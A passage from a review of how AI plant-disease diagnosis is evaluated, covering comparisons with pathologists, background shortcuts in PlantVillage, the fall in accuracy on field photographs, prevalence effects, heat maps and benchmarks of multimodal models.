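Long and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the diseased leaves by covering them with black rectangles in some of the photographs. The model did much worse in four of the five categories, as expected if it relied on the leaves, but it still recognised most of the mildew. Many of the mildew photographs came from a glasshouse, with black plant pots in view, so the model may have learned to associate pots with mildew. The result is harder to interpret because the model also labelled many masked photographs of other diseases as mildew, and the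 black rectangles may have looked like pots. Either way, the model had learned to associate mildew with something other than the fungus.

Photographs take away some of the evidence a pathologist would normally use. Long and colleagues write that pathologists would probably be more accurate with real plants, because they could look closer and change their viewing angle. Each photograph's label came from a pathologist who had visited the site and confirmed that only one disease was present, while the five participants had to identify the disease from a single photograph.

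Sites also matter for the model because the test photographs probably came from many of the same places as the training photographs. The team photographed each category in at least four locations, then divided the photographs into training and test sets. CerealConv's lead applies to those conditions, and Long and colleagues recommend testing it in the field.

### Comparisons since then

An independent test of a commercial app would be more useful to a farmer than a laboratory model's score. The most informative test available for Plantix is old. According to the PlantwisePlus Blog (2020), run by the agricultural non-profit CABI, experts from CABI and two research institutes tested the app on 900 cases from India's 2019 monsoon season. Its first answer was correct in just over 51% of cases. When it gave a ranked list of up to three diseases, the list included the correct one 75% of the time.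 The experts' organisations had also worked with Plantix to improve the app, so the test was not fully independent. The experts' diagnoses served as the correct answers, and no farmers or extension officers diagnosed the cases for comparison. The app has changed since, and the company's own accuracy figures don't include a human comparison either.

The 75% also overstates how much a list of three diseases helps the farmer, who still has to choose one. If the list includes both a fungal and a bacterial disease, the farmer can't tell from it whether to buy a fungicide.

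Later studies with human participants mostly compare something other than diagnosis. In *CVW-Etr* (2024), a study of verticillium wilt in cotton, four practitioners and farmers rated disease severity in 300 plants by eye, and four graduate students rated the same plants with an app. Sixteen cotton experts then rescored the plants. The students were much faster, and the other group made more errors as the work went on. But the groups differed in training as well as tools, so a fairer design would have had the same people work with and without the app.

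Machines that scout whole fields may spare people tiring work. NCAT's *Disease-Spotting Robot Attains Accuracy of Human Scouts* (2025) reports a claim by Cornell University scientists that a vineyard robot can be as accurate as human scouts and let one operator do the work of four or five. The article gives no accuracy figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

Some studies use experts as judges. For *BananaVLM* (2026), five agronomists compared pairs of answers about banana diseases, one from a multimodal model tuned for the task and one from the original model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned model in 975 of 990 comparisons, partly because it named a disease and a treatment where the original model often gave a generic answer or told the farmer to consult an expert. This is strong evidence that the tuning worked, but it doesn't show whether the tuned model is as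 good as an agronomist, because the comparisons included no agronomists' answers. Judges who reward definite answers may also penalise a model for being properly cautious.

User ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a study of an advisory system in Ghana, includes a questionnaire on how far extension officers agree that the AI correctly identifies pests from their photographs, but officers who don't recognise a pest can't judge whether the AI is right.

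### Do people do better with AI help?

In practice, an extension officer or pathologist will often combine a system's answer with their own judgement. *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture* (Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to divide the work in a California vineyard. The researchers had an AI research system build a model that forecasts which vines will develop red leaves, a symptom of two serious viral diseases. People still had to find and judge the leaves. The vineyard's scouts recorded red leaves in autumn 2025 without seeing the forecasts, and the researchers used those records to simulate different ways of searching.

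In one simulation, scouts checked every third row and widened the search wherever they found red leaves. After covering 45% of the vine positions, they would have reached 85.8% of the new red-leaf records. Adding the forecasts to the search raised this to 94.1%, mainly by sending scouts to the right parts of the vineyard. The simulation measured how well scouts would find symptoms. Red leaves have several causes, so confirming a virus still needs a laboratory test.

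The same AI system did worse at planning the laboratory sampling. It chose 50 vines, but the team could sample only 41 because the plan didn't say how to replace missing vines, even though a person who has worked in a vineyard would expect gaps in the rows. The researchers' own plan yielded samples from 97 of 100 vines.

The clearest measurements of how AI help affects diagnosis come from medicine. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) pooled studies of clinicians who judged skin images with and without AI help. With help, they found 81.1% of the cancers, up from 74.8%, and correctly cleared 86.1% of the harmless cases, up from 81.5%.

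How much an AI helps people depends on how good its advice is. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, first alone and then with answers from an invented AI, which were right for 18 images and wrong for three. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. They had already done worse on the three images with wrong advice, and the gap widened when they saw the advice. They also ignored some correct advice, since accepting every answer would have given them a score of 86%. An extension officer with a plant app would probably face the same two problems, though officers may trust an app more or less than doctors trust an invented AI.

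### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should draw the cases at random from the plants that farmers ask about, before seeing any system's answers. They should also keep the cases for which a system gives no answer. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026), which compares seven systems with one another but not with people, left out 12.5% of its photographs because one system's crop classifier gave no answer for them. If those photographs were the difficult ones, every system's score on the rest would be too high.

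If a random sample contains too few cases of a rare disease, researchers can add more, as long as they weight the results to match how often each disease actually occurs. For example, a system that is right on 90% of common cases and 50% of rare ones would score 70% on a sample with equal numbers of each, but 86% in a region where one case in ten is rare.

A test of who reads photographs better should also give the pathologist and the system the same photographs, facts about the crop and list of possible answers. A farmer instead needs to know whether to rely on the app or wait for an extension officer. To test that, the officer would visit the plant and the app would get the photographs that the farmer took. Neither test can replace the other, and a test on photographs alone will usually underrate the officer.

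The reference standard should come from a laboratory or from people who neither labelled the system's training images nor take part in the test. Otherwise the system can score well by agreeing with the people who labelled its training images, as Nuru may have done. The system and the people it is compared with must also diagnose the same cases. In the Thai citrus study, Thepbandit and colleagues scored their model and their pathologists on different leaves.

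Comparisons between models and people also depend on who the people are. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Understand Agricultural Scenes?* (2025), volunteers scored 34.7% on questions about farm images, where random guessing would have scored 19%. GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, scored 43.0%. The researchers had told the volunteers only how to format their answers. Beating untrained volunteers does not imply that a model could replace an extension officer.

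### Testing the difference

When a model and a pathologist diagnose the same cases, they usually agree on most of them, and only the disagreements show which is better. If the model gets 85 of 100 leaves right and the pathologist gets 78 of the same leaves right, McNemar's test compares the number of leaves that only the model got right with the number that only the pathologist got right.

| | Pathologist right | Pathologist wrong | Total |
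|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| Model wrong | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Call the number of leaves on which only the model was right b, and the number on which only the pathologist was right c. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is 8 and c is 1, so χ² is 49/9, or 5.4. If the two were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

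If the two sides disagree more often, with b at 19 and c at 12, the totals are still 85 and 78, but χ² is 49/31, or about 1.6, which isn't significant. The model's lead of seven leaves could easily be luck when the two sides disagree on 31. An ordinary chi-square test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different leaves. It gives about 1.6 in both cases, so it misses the difference in the first. Long and colleagues used a test of this kind for their wheat comparison.

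The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. The exact version of the test treats each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin. With nine disagreements, the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one is 20/512, or 3.9%.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025) used the exact test to compare a model with four doctors on Spitz tumours, skin growths that can look like melanoma. On 100 cases, the model scored 89% and the doctors averaged 77%, but the difference was significant for only one doctor. On a harder task with 50 cases, the model scored 54% and the doctors averaged 36%, and no difference was significant. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, because each additional doctor makes it more likely that a significant difference will appear by chance.

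Fifty cases are rarely enough to compare a model with a pathologist. If the model is right and the pathologist wrong on 10% of photographs, and the reverse is true on 5%, the model's true lead is five percentage points. A study would need about 470 photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead. The wheat team's 999 would have been enough to compare the model with any one of the team's pathologists, if the team had chosen the photographs at random.

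## Why does accuracy fall on photographs taken on farms?

A model's test photographs usually come from the same collection as its training photographs, so quirks of that collection help the model on the test but not on a farm. Farm photographs may also show milder symptoms, mixed infections or diseases missing from the training set, and a given disease may be much rarer on farms than in the test.

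### Learning the set-up instead of the disease

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, so the model can learn to rely on any pattern that occurs with a label. If a team photographs all its blighted tomato leaves on a cloudy day and all its healthy ones on a sunny day, the model can get every answer right from brightness alone, without using the lesions. It will also do well on test photographs picked at random from the same two days, because brightness separates those too. But it will misdiagnose a healthy plant that a farmer photographs in cloudy weather.

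PlantVillage makes such shortcuts possible. The collectors removed each leaf from the plant, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera, in sun or under cloud. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) tested how much a model could learn from the background alone. Noyan reduced each of the 54,305 photographs to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels show the background and the light but not the disease. Noyan then trained a simple model on 80% of these reduced photographs and tested it on the rest.

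The model named the right crop and condition for 49.0% of the test photographs. Random guessing among 38 categories would get 2.6% right. As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds, where the model scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

The 2.6% baseline is a little too low because the categories differ in size. *New perspectives on plant disease characterization based on deep learning* (Lee, Goëau and colleagues, 2020) lists 5,507 photographs of orange leaves with huanglongbing, so a model that always gave that answer would score 10%. The eight-pixel model still scored almost five times as high. Its score shows that the background contains clues to the answer, but not that a network given the whole leaf relies on them.

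### Does removing the background help?

Removing the background does not solve the problem. Mohanty and colleagues tried this in 2016, using a script to cut the leaves out of their backgrounds. Their best model's average F1 score on PlantVillage was 0.993 with backgrounds and 0.992 without. But the model that did best on 121 web photographs from other sources had been trained on the cut-out leaves, and its accuracy there was 31.4%, down from 99%. The model that did best on a second outside set, of 119 photographs, had been trained on ordinary colour photographs and had about the same accuracy.

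Noyan argues that the camera and the light affect the leaf as well as the background. To test this, Noyan trained models on a single number, the blurriness of the picture. The models scored 11.7% with whole photographs, 10.0% with the leaf alone and 10.8% with the background alone. Noyan concludes that removing the background does not remove the bias. The argument is plausible, but these scores support it only weakly, because always answering "huanglongbing" would score about as well.

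Changing the background during training seems more useful than deleting it. *Deep convolutional neural networks for mobile capture device-based crop disease classification* (Picon, Alvarez-Gila and colleagues, 2018) describes a wheat model that failed when something in the background looked like a disease. The researchers then pasted some of the training leaves onto unrelated pictures. With photographs cropped to the leaf, the new backgrounds raised balanced accuracy on early infections from 0.87 to 0.92 for Septoria, from 0.75 to 0.86 for rust and from 0.71 to 0.81 for tan spot, another fungal disease. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased leaves a model catches and the share of other leaves it clears.

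### Scoring the leaf and the background separately

*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) used similar training and then measured how much the background still mattered. The researchers used 20,638 PlantVillage photographs of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 categories. After ordinary training, they retrained the model on equal shares of original photographs, leaves on a black background and leaves on blurred noise. They then tested it on three versions of the same 3,109 photographs.

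| Version of the test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |

They summarise the result in a background bias coefficient (BBC):

BBC = (accuracy on whole images − accuracy on backgrounds) / accuracy on whole images

Here it is (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97, or 0.762. Despite the name, a value closer to 1 means less reliance on the background.

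Molhi and colleagues interpret the coefficient of 0.762 as the share of the model's predictive ability that comes from the leaf. That can't be right, because images of the leaf alone gave 98% of the accuracy that whole images did. The coefficient also can't reach 1 unless the model does worse than guessing. The largest category makes up 15.5% of the photographs, so a model that ignored the background and always chose that category would have a coefficient of 0.84.

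Some of the 23.58% may even come from the disease, because the team's script found leaves by colour and may have left discoloured tissue in the "background". The outline of the leaf could also remain visible.

The main weakness is that the team reports the coefficient only for the retrained model, so readers can't tell whether the retraining reduced the bias. The team also didn't test the model on field photographs.

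### Laboratory-trained models on field photographs

Ten years after Mohanty's result, models trained only on laboratory photographs still do badly on field photographs. Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (*Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, 2026) and Ho-Lam and Nguyen (*TinyCNN*, 2026) each trained models on PlantVillage and tested them on PlantDoc, the collection of web pictures. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (*AgriPath*, 2026) combined several public collections and kept laboratory and field photographs apart. All scores below are out of 100.

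| Study | Model | Measure | Laboratory photographs | Field photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalwanga and colleagues | ResNet-18 classifier | Macro-F1 | 98.9 | 11.5 |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen | MobileNetV2 classifier | Accuracy | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen | TinyCNN, a very small classifier | Accuracy | 98.9 | 13.1 |
| Mooraj and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier | Macro-F1 | 97.5 | 6.3 |
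| Mooraj and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model | Macro-F1 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The field scores probably exaggerate how badly the models recognise disease. Even after training on PlantDoc, Nalwanga and colleagues' classifier scored only 57.4 on held-out photographs from it, and some of the collection's labels are wrong. Ho-Lam and Nguyen tested on just 252 photographs, so the true score behind their 28.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 34%. In Mooraj and colleagues' collection, some conditions have only field photographs, so a model trained only on laboratory photographs could not have learned them.

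The models also make errors by misidentifying the crop. In the 2016 study, Mohanty and colleagues told the model which crop was in each of the 121 web photographs, excluding crops with only one possible answer. Accuracy was then 47.8%, compared with 22.5% for random guessing.

A model that scores well on a second collection of photographs may still do poorly on farm photographs if the second collection resembles the one it trained on. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026), models trained on PlantVillage's grape leaves or similar controlled collections often scored close to 100% on photographs from each other's collections. The same models scored between 17% and 32% on GVLiD, a collection of vineyard photographs.

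FieldPlant is a cleaner field collection than PlantDoc because its 5,170 photographs come directly from plantations. Moupojou, Tagne and colleagues (2023), who gathered them, found that classifiers did better on FieldPlant than on PlantDoc, but this comparison doesn't measure the fall in accuracy from laboratory to field. The three 2026 studies in the table used PlantDoc, not FieldPlant.

### Training on field photographs

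Training on field photographs as well as laboratory ones helps a great deal. When Mooraj and colleagues did this, the ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier's field score rose from 6.3 to 74.6. On 12 conditions with a balanced supply of both kinds, their classifier scored about 94 on laboratory photographs and 82 on field photographs. The test included at most 23 field photographs of each condition, so the exact gap is uncertain.

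Training on a larger collection doesn't always make a classifier more accurate. Nalwanga and colleagues pooled 167,427 photographs from six collections in the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania. The same type of classifier that had scored 11.5 on PlantDoc after training on PlantVillage scored 37.9 after training on the pool. They present this as a partial recovery, but the pool contained 80% of PlantDoc, so this wasn't a test on an unfamiliar source. The classifier trained on PlantDoc alone had scored 57.4. PlantDoc makes up only 1.5% of the pool, which may be too little to influence the model much.

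Pooling laboratory and field photographs can also create new shortcuts. Noyan cites a study that extended PlantVillage to 58 categories, 18 with only field photographs and 28 with only laboratory ones. A model that learns to tell a field from a laboratory can rule out many wrong categories without using any information from the leaf.

Retraining on local photographs is probably the best remedy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) describes 14 models trained on 1,366 peach leaves from public sources. On 180 photographs from a commercial orchard, 12 of the 14 did worse, and the average loss was 0.21 in macro-F1. Retraining only the last part of a network on orchard photographs rarely helped enough, but retraining the whole network brought the best model to 94.59% accuracy. The 180 photographs had to be divided between training and testing, so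 the test set must have been small. The accuracy would be consistent with 35 correct answers out of 37, and at that size one more mistake would have lowered it by almost three points.

### Early symptoms and mixed infections

The cassava app's trouble with mild symptoms is common. PlantVillage shows only late-stage disease, according to Picon and colleagues, and shrinking a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels can erase an early spot. Their wheat model caught 61% of early rust infections in shrunken photographs, but 87% when they cut the image of the leaf into pieces and fed each piece to the network separately. Using the pieces did not make the model worse at recognising leaves without rust. Nalwanga's, Ho-Lam's and Molhi's teams still used 224 × 224 pixels in 2026.

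Mixed infections are a problem for any classifier that uses softmax, because a strong score for one disease pushes down the others. Picon and colleagues replaced it with the sigmoid formula, which treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question:

p(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(i)))

Suppose a tomato leaf has both Septoria leaf spot and early blight, and the raw scores are 3 for Septoria, 2 for early blight and −3 for bacterial spot. Softmax gives 73%, 27% and 0.2%, which looks like a fairly clear case of Septoria. Sigmoid gives 95%, 88% and 5%, so the grower learns about both diseases. Sigmoid only helps if the training labels record every disease on the leaf, and each leaf in PlantVillage has only one label.

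### Diseases and crops missing from the training list

A classifier can't name a disease that isn't among its labels, and it may do badly even with a disease it was trained on if the crop is new to it. Lee and colleagues removed all the pepper photographs from PlantVillage's training set and then tested their models on pepper leaves. One of the two pepper conditions was bacterial spot, which was still in the training set on peach and tomato.

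Two models shared the same starting network. The one trained on combinations of crop and disease correctly classified about 35% of the pepper leaves, while the one trained on disease names alone correctly classified about 63%. The models often mistook healthy pepper leaves for the citrus disease huanglongbing. An app given the name of the crop could have ruled that out, but a farmer whose crop isn't on the app's list may not have that option. These were laboratory photographs, so field photographs of a new crop would probably be harder still to classify.

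### New varieties, regions and photographers

Symptoms vary with the plant variety. A partly resistant wheat may show small flecks where a susceptible one has large rust pustules. Regions also differ in their diseases, soils and light, but these effects are hard to separate from those of the camera and the photographer.

Nalwanga and colleagues compare results for maize, which appears in five of their six collections. Their pooled model's disease score for maize ranges from 36 on PlantDoc to 65 on PlantVillage, and they attribute the variation mainly to photographic conditions. But the scores for single crops seem to count plant conditions that are absent from a collection as zeros. For example, the Indian banana collection contains no other crop, yet its score is 99.6 overall and 66 for banana. The maize scores therefore can't be compared between regions.

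Testing a model on fields that weren't in its training data is a better check. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) describes 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves from 23 fields. The researchers took the training and test photographs from different fields, or from different seasons for the few diseases where that wasn't possible. Picon and colleagues took the weaker precaution of keeping all photographs from the same day in one set.

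Even "field" photographs rarely come from farmers. Technicians took the photographs for Picon's main collection, with instructions to photograph the upper surface of expanded leaves and avoid direct light. Technicians from the chemical company BASF also took the pictures for a test in real conditions, where the best version of the model had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 for Septoria and 0.98 for rust. But the diseases were at an advanced stage, and the test included only 27 healthy leaves. PlantDoc's pictures come from websites, which tend to show clear examples. A farmer may send a blurred photograph, stand too far away or photograph the wrong leaf, so scores on these collections probably overstate accuracy on farms.

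### When the disease is rare

A system can keep the same error rates on a farm and still give many more wrong diagnoses. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased plants that it catches (the same as recall), and its specificity is the share of plants without the disease that it clears. Neither says how often a positive result is right. That also depends on prevalence, the share of plants that have the disease:

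share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows what happens to 1,000 plants when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Half the plants diseased | 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 450 | 45 |
| Plants without the disease | 500 | 950 |
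| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |

When 5% of plants have the disease, about two in three positive results are false alarms, because healthy plants far outnumber diseased ones. For 90% of positive results to be correct at that rate, the system would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

Error rates of this size are realistic. One version of Picon's model detected rust with 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity. About 40% of the team's photographs showed rust, and at that prevalence 86% of the model's positive results would be correct. In a field where 5% of leaves had rust, 33% would be.

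Farmers mostly photograph plants that look sick, so disease is usually more common in their photographs than in the field. But a particular disease can still be rare among sick plants. A robot or worker photographing every tenth plant will photograph mostly healthy ones.

When diseases are more or less common in use than in the training photographs, the probability a classifier should assign to each one also changes. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) lists this difference in frequency among the main kinds of mismatch between training and use, along with changes in colour, texture and pose. Many teams show the network each disease equally often in training so that it also learns the rare ones, but the resulting scores treat all diseases as equally common.

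If the scores are otherwise reliable, developers can correct them by multiplying each score by the disease's local frequency, then rescaling so that they add up to 100%. For example, if the model gives 70% to a rare disease that causes 5% of local cases and 30% to a common one that causes the other 95%, the corrected scores are 11% and 89%. The correction needs good local figures, and an outdated survey could cause the corrected scores to miss a new outbreak.

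### What heat maps can show

A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a model's answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes the grid of features in one of the network's last layers and measures how much a small change in each feature would alter the score for the chosen disease. It then adds up the features in each cell of the grid, weighted by these measurements.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen used Grad-CAM heat maps to see which parts of PlantDoc photographs influenced the models' predictions. In every example they show, more than 80% of the heat lay outside the leaf, even where the model had correctly called a leaf healthy. They conclude that the models had partly learned to recognise photographic conditions instead of symptoms. This fits the poor scores, but it is weak evidence on its own because they picked the examples. Evenly spread heat would also fall 80% outside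 a leaf that fills a fifth of the picture. They treat the measure as qualitative because it depends on how software outlines the leaf.

A heatmap that highlights the leaf doesn't prove that the model recognises the disease. Lee and colleagues found that their networks often responded most strongly to the veins rather than to the largest diseased area. They suspected that the models were identifying the crop, so they trained on disease names alone. This helped a lot with the unfamiliar pepper leaves, but on photographs of familiar crops from one outside source, it raised accuracy only from 45.3% to 46.2%.

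Mohanty and colleagues used a map of one apple leaf to show that their network had learned to respond to diseased spots, although their best models failed on more than two thirds of outside photographs. A heat map also can't reveal a shortcut that lies in the leaf itself. If a model uses the colour of the light on the day the leaf was photographed, the map will highlight the leaf and look reassuring. Heat maps are also too coarse for early spots. In a ResNet with a 224 × 224 input, each cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can't show whether the model used a spot two pixels wide.

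A heat map is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test next. If it highlights the background, researchers can replace the background and see whether the answer changes. They can also cover the leaves, as in the test that exposed CerealConv's problem with mildew. These tests directly measure how changing the photograph affects the answer, although a model may also react to the alteration itself.

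## How well do general-purpose multimodal models diagnose plant disease?

General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini are worse at naming a plant disease from a photograph than specialised models trained on similar photographs. When answering in their own words, the best general models in the studies below gave the expected name for 40% to 56% of the photographs. The true gap may be smaller, because most of these tests favoured the specialised models. None of the tests included the strongest general models of late 2026.

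### Scoring answers in free text

Researchers score a classifier by checking whether the disease name it picks from a list matches the correct one. With a multimodal model, they also have to decide which answers count as the same disease, because the model might call it "huanglongbing" in one reply and "citrus greening" in the next, and surround the name with a paragraph of explanation.

Digital Green, the organisation behind FarmerChat, used a script to standardise disease and pest names in its September 2026 study, *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*. The script removes filler words, so "leaf miner damage" becomes "leaf miner", and replaces scientific and regional names, so "Panama disease" becomes "fusarium wilt". It keeps words such as "early", "late", "downy" and "powdery", because without them early blight and late blight would count as one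 disease, and a fungicide that works on one may fail on the other.

The researchers then scored each answer twice. The strict score requires the same name. The generous score also accepts an answer if either name contains the other, so "mosaic virus" counts as correct for "cucumber mosaic virus". "Blight" would also count as correct for late blight, although a farmer couldn't choose a fungicide from that answer. The strict score can reject correct answers that are worded unusually, and the generous score can accept answers that are too vague. Vague answers are common. Plant family names, such as "cucurbit" for cucumber, made up 29.5% of one multimodal model's errors in identifying the crop.

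Models that answer in free text can also ask follow-up questions, which is useful because FarmerChat's users often send a photograph with no text. Digital Green trained a small multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that can ask for a specific second photograph. For a maize plant with suspected fall armyworm, it asked for a close-up of the whorl, where the young leaves emerge, to check for the caterpillar's head markings. It asked for a second photograph for 57.5% of the test photographs, including 1,288 of the 2,452 for which it had already named the crop and the problem correctly. The test supplied no second photographs, so there's no evidence yet that the requests improve the diagnosis, and some farmers may give up before sending one.

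### Seven systems on farmers' photographs

Digital Green compared seven systems on 10,335 photographs from FarmerChat users, covering 20 crops. Two were classifiers that its researchers had trained, DaViT-Base and YOLO26x-cls. Another two were versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, from before and after the researchers trained it. The other three were Plantix, which FarmerChat currently uses, and two general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the strict scores, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

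| System | Crop correct | Disease or pest correct | No diagnosis | Correct when it gave a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaViT-Base | 95.4% | 73.3% | 0% | 73% |
| YOLO26x-cls | 93.8% | 68.4% | 0% | 68% |
| Plantix | 91.5% | 42.6% | 36.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.2% | 39.1% | 14.7% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training | 94.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 56% |
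| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 73.3% | 13.0% | 45.1% | 24% |

The diagnosis scores cover only 7,636 of the photographs. The researchers left out photographs whose label was "healthy" or unspecified, and those labeled only by Plantix. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a system finds disease in a healthy plant.

GPT-5.4 scored low largely because of photographs for which it gave no diagnosis or listed several candidates. When it named one problem, it matched the label 70% of the time, almost as often as DaViT-Base. But the two models' figures cover different photographs, and GPT-5.4 probably didn't settle on one diagnosis for many of the harder ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a single diagnosis much more often, but more than half of those diagnoses were wrong.

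Some of the gap comes from how the answers are worded. Under the generous rule, Plantix rises to 53.5%, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 47.0% and GPT-5.4 to 45.9%. DaViT-Base gains less, reaching 77.4%, because it already answers with names from the label list.

### Who wrote the labels?

The bigger problem is the reference standard, which came almost entirely from AI models. Eight models each named the crop and the problem in every photograph, and five of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Pixtral Large) voted on the label. The researchers excluded Plantix and the models they planned to train from the vote so that no system would help label its own test, but they then tested GPT-5.4, which had voted.

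If two of the other voters chose early blight and two chose Septoria leaf spot, GPT-5.4's vote could decide the label, and its own answer would then automatically be correct. Voting on the labels probably raised its score, so its lead of about one point over Gemini 3.5 Flash is little evidence that it diagnoses better.

The two classifiers had a greater advantage because they learned from about 83,000 photographs labelled mainly by the same panel. Their scores therefore measure how well they predict the panel's vote, including its mistakes. These mistakes may be common, since the models on the panel often disagreed. When one of them named a disease or pest, its answer matched the final label only 66–78% of the time, depending on the model.

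DaViT-Base also chooses from a short list, because it identifies the crop first and then considers only the diseases known on that crop, typically about ten. It is probably still the best of the seven on these photographs, since it leads Plantix by 24 points even under the generous rule. It is not known how much of that lead would remain in a test against experts' labels.

DaViT-Base performs much worse on rare diseases. In a separate test, it named the disease correctly in 77.9% of 16,273 photographs, but its macro-F1, which gives every disease equal weight, was only 0.418. The researchers don't report macro-F1 for the general models, so it isn't clear whether those do better on rare diseases.

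Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's diagnosis score from 13.0% to 33.0%, but the researchers consider the higher score unreliable because some training labels came from Plantix. They treat all the diagnosis scores as provisional.

### A chain of questions about one plant

PlantInquiryVQA, the benchmark in *Thinking Like a Botanist*, tests whether models can work through a case by asking them a chain of questions about each photograph. A chain may start with the visible symptoms and go on to the cause, the likely spread and the treatment. The benchmark contains 138,068 questions about 24,950 photographs. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 0.444 for disease identification and 0.188 for clinical utility.

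The disease identification score is the share of answers that contain the correct name, so "early blight or Septoria leaf spot" would count as correct for either disease.

The 0.444 also depends on help that a chatbot wouldn't have in real use. It is the same as the score the researchers list for a set-up in which the model sees the correct answers to all the earlier questions in the chain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.347 when it saw its own earlier answers instead, which is the closest of the three set-ups to a real conversation, and 0.264 when it saw each question alone.

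Clinical utility combines three scores:

clinical utility = 0.5 × identification + 0.3 × advice − 0.2 × (1 − safety)

The advice score measures how much the treatment words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. The maximum score is 0.8, so 0.188 is a little under a quarter of the maximum.

The safety score is meant to penalise a model for telling a farmer that a sick plant is fine. It is 1 minus the share of answers about diseased plants that contain the word "healthy". Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.147, so about 85% of its answers about diseased plants contained the word. But good advice such as "remove the infected leaves to protect the healthy ones" also lowers the score, so a low score is poor evidence that the model called sick plants healthy. Even with a perfect safety score, the model's clinical utility would have been about 0.36, which is still low.

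In 70% of its misdiagnoses, Gemini 3 Flash named a disease that was more common in the collection than the true one. A farmer whose crop has a rare disease is therefore likely to get the name of a more common one.

Describing symptoms well doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned about half of the symptoms in the reference descriptions but named the disease in only 22% of cases. Symptom scores are unreliable for comparing models, however, because a Qwen model wrote the reference descriptions and experts checked only some of them. Four of the five models with the highest symptom scores were also from the Qwen family.

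The researchers also gave two models a list of diagnostic questions, such as whether the edges of the spots looked water-soaked, before asking for a diagnosis. Both did better than when asked directly, reaching 48.8% and 47.4%. Some of the improvement may come from hints in the questions, which the researchers had generated from the symptoms in each photograph.

### Training a small model for the task

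A small model can beat a much larger one if it has been trained on enough similar photographs. In *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-3B on about 9,000 photographs covering 33 diseases and healthy leaves. GPT-4o drafted an explanation of each diagnosis, and an agricultural engineer corrected the drafts. The team tested the trained model and four others on 1,000 photographs from the same pool. They also asked people to rate the models' explanations without telling them which model had written each one.

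| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Rating of explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, after training | 73.1% | 0.466 | 4.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.8% | 0.141 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.7% | 0.105 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.9% | 0.053 | 4.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, before training | 14.4% | 0.023 | 3.40 |

The test favoured the trained model because its training photographs came from the same collections as the test photographs, including PlantVillage. An answer also counted as correct only if it contained the label's exact name, which the trained model had learned. A general model that answered "*Venturia inaequalis*", the fungus that causes apple scab, would have been marked wrong. The test photographs were also easier to diagnose than a farmer's would be, because the experts had removed those with ambiguous or overlapping symptoms.

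Mahmood and colleagues credit the explanations for the improvement. But they didn't train a comparison model on the photographs and disease names alone, and 9,000 labelled photographs would probably have helped a great deal without any explanations.

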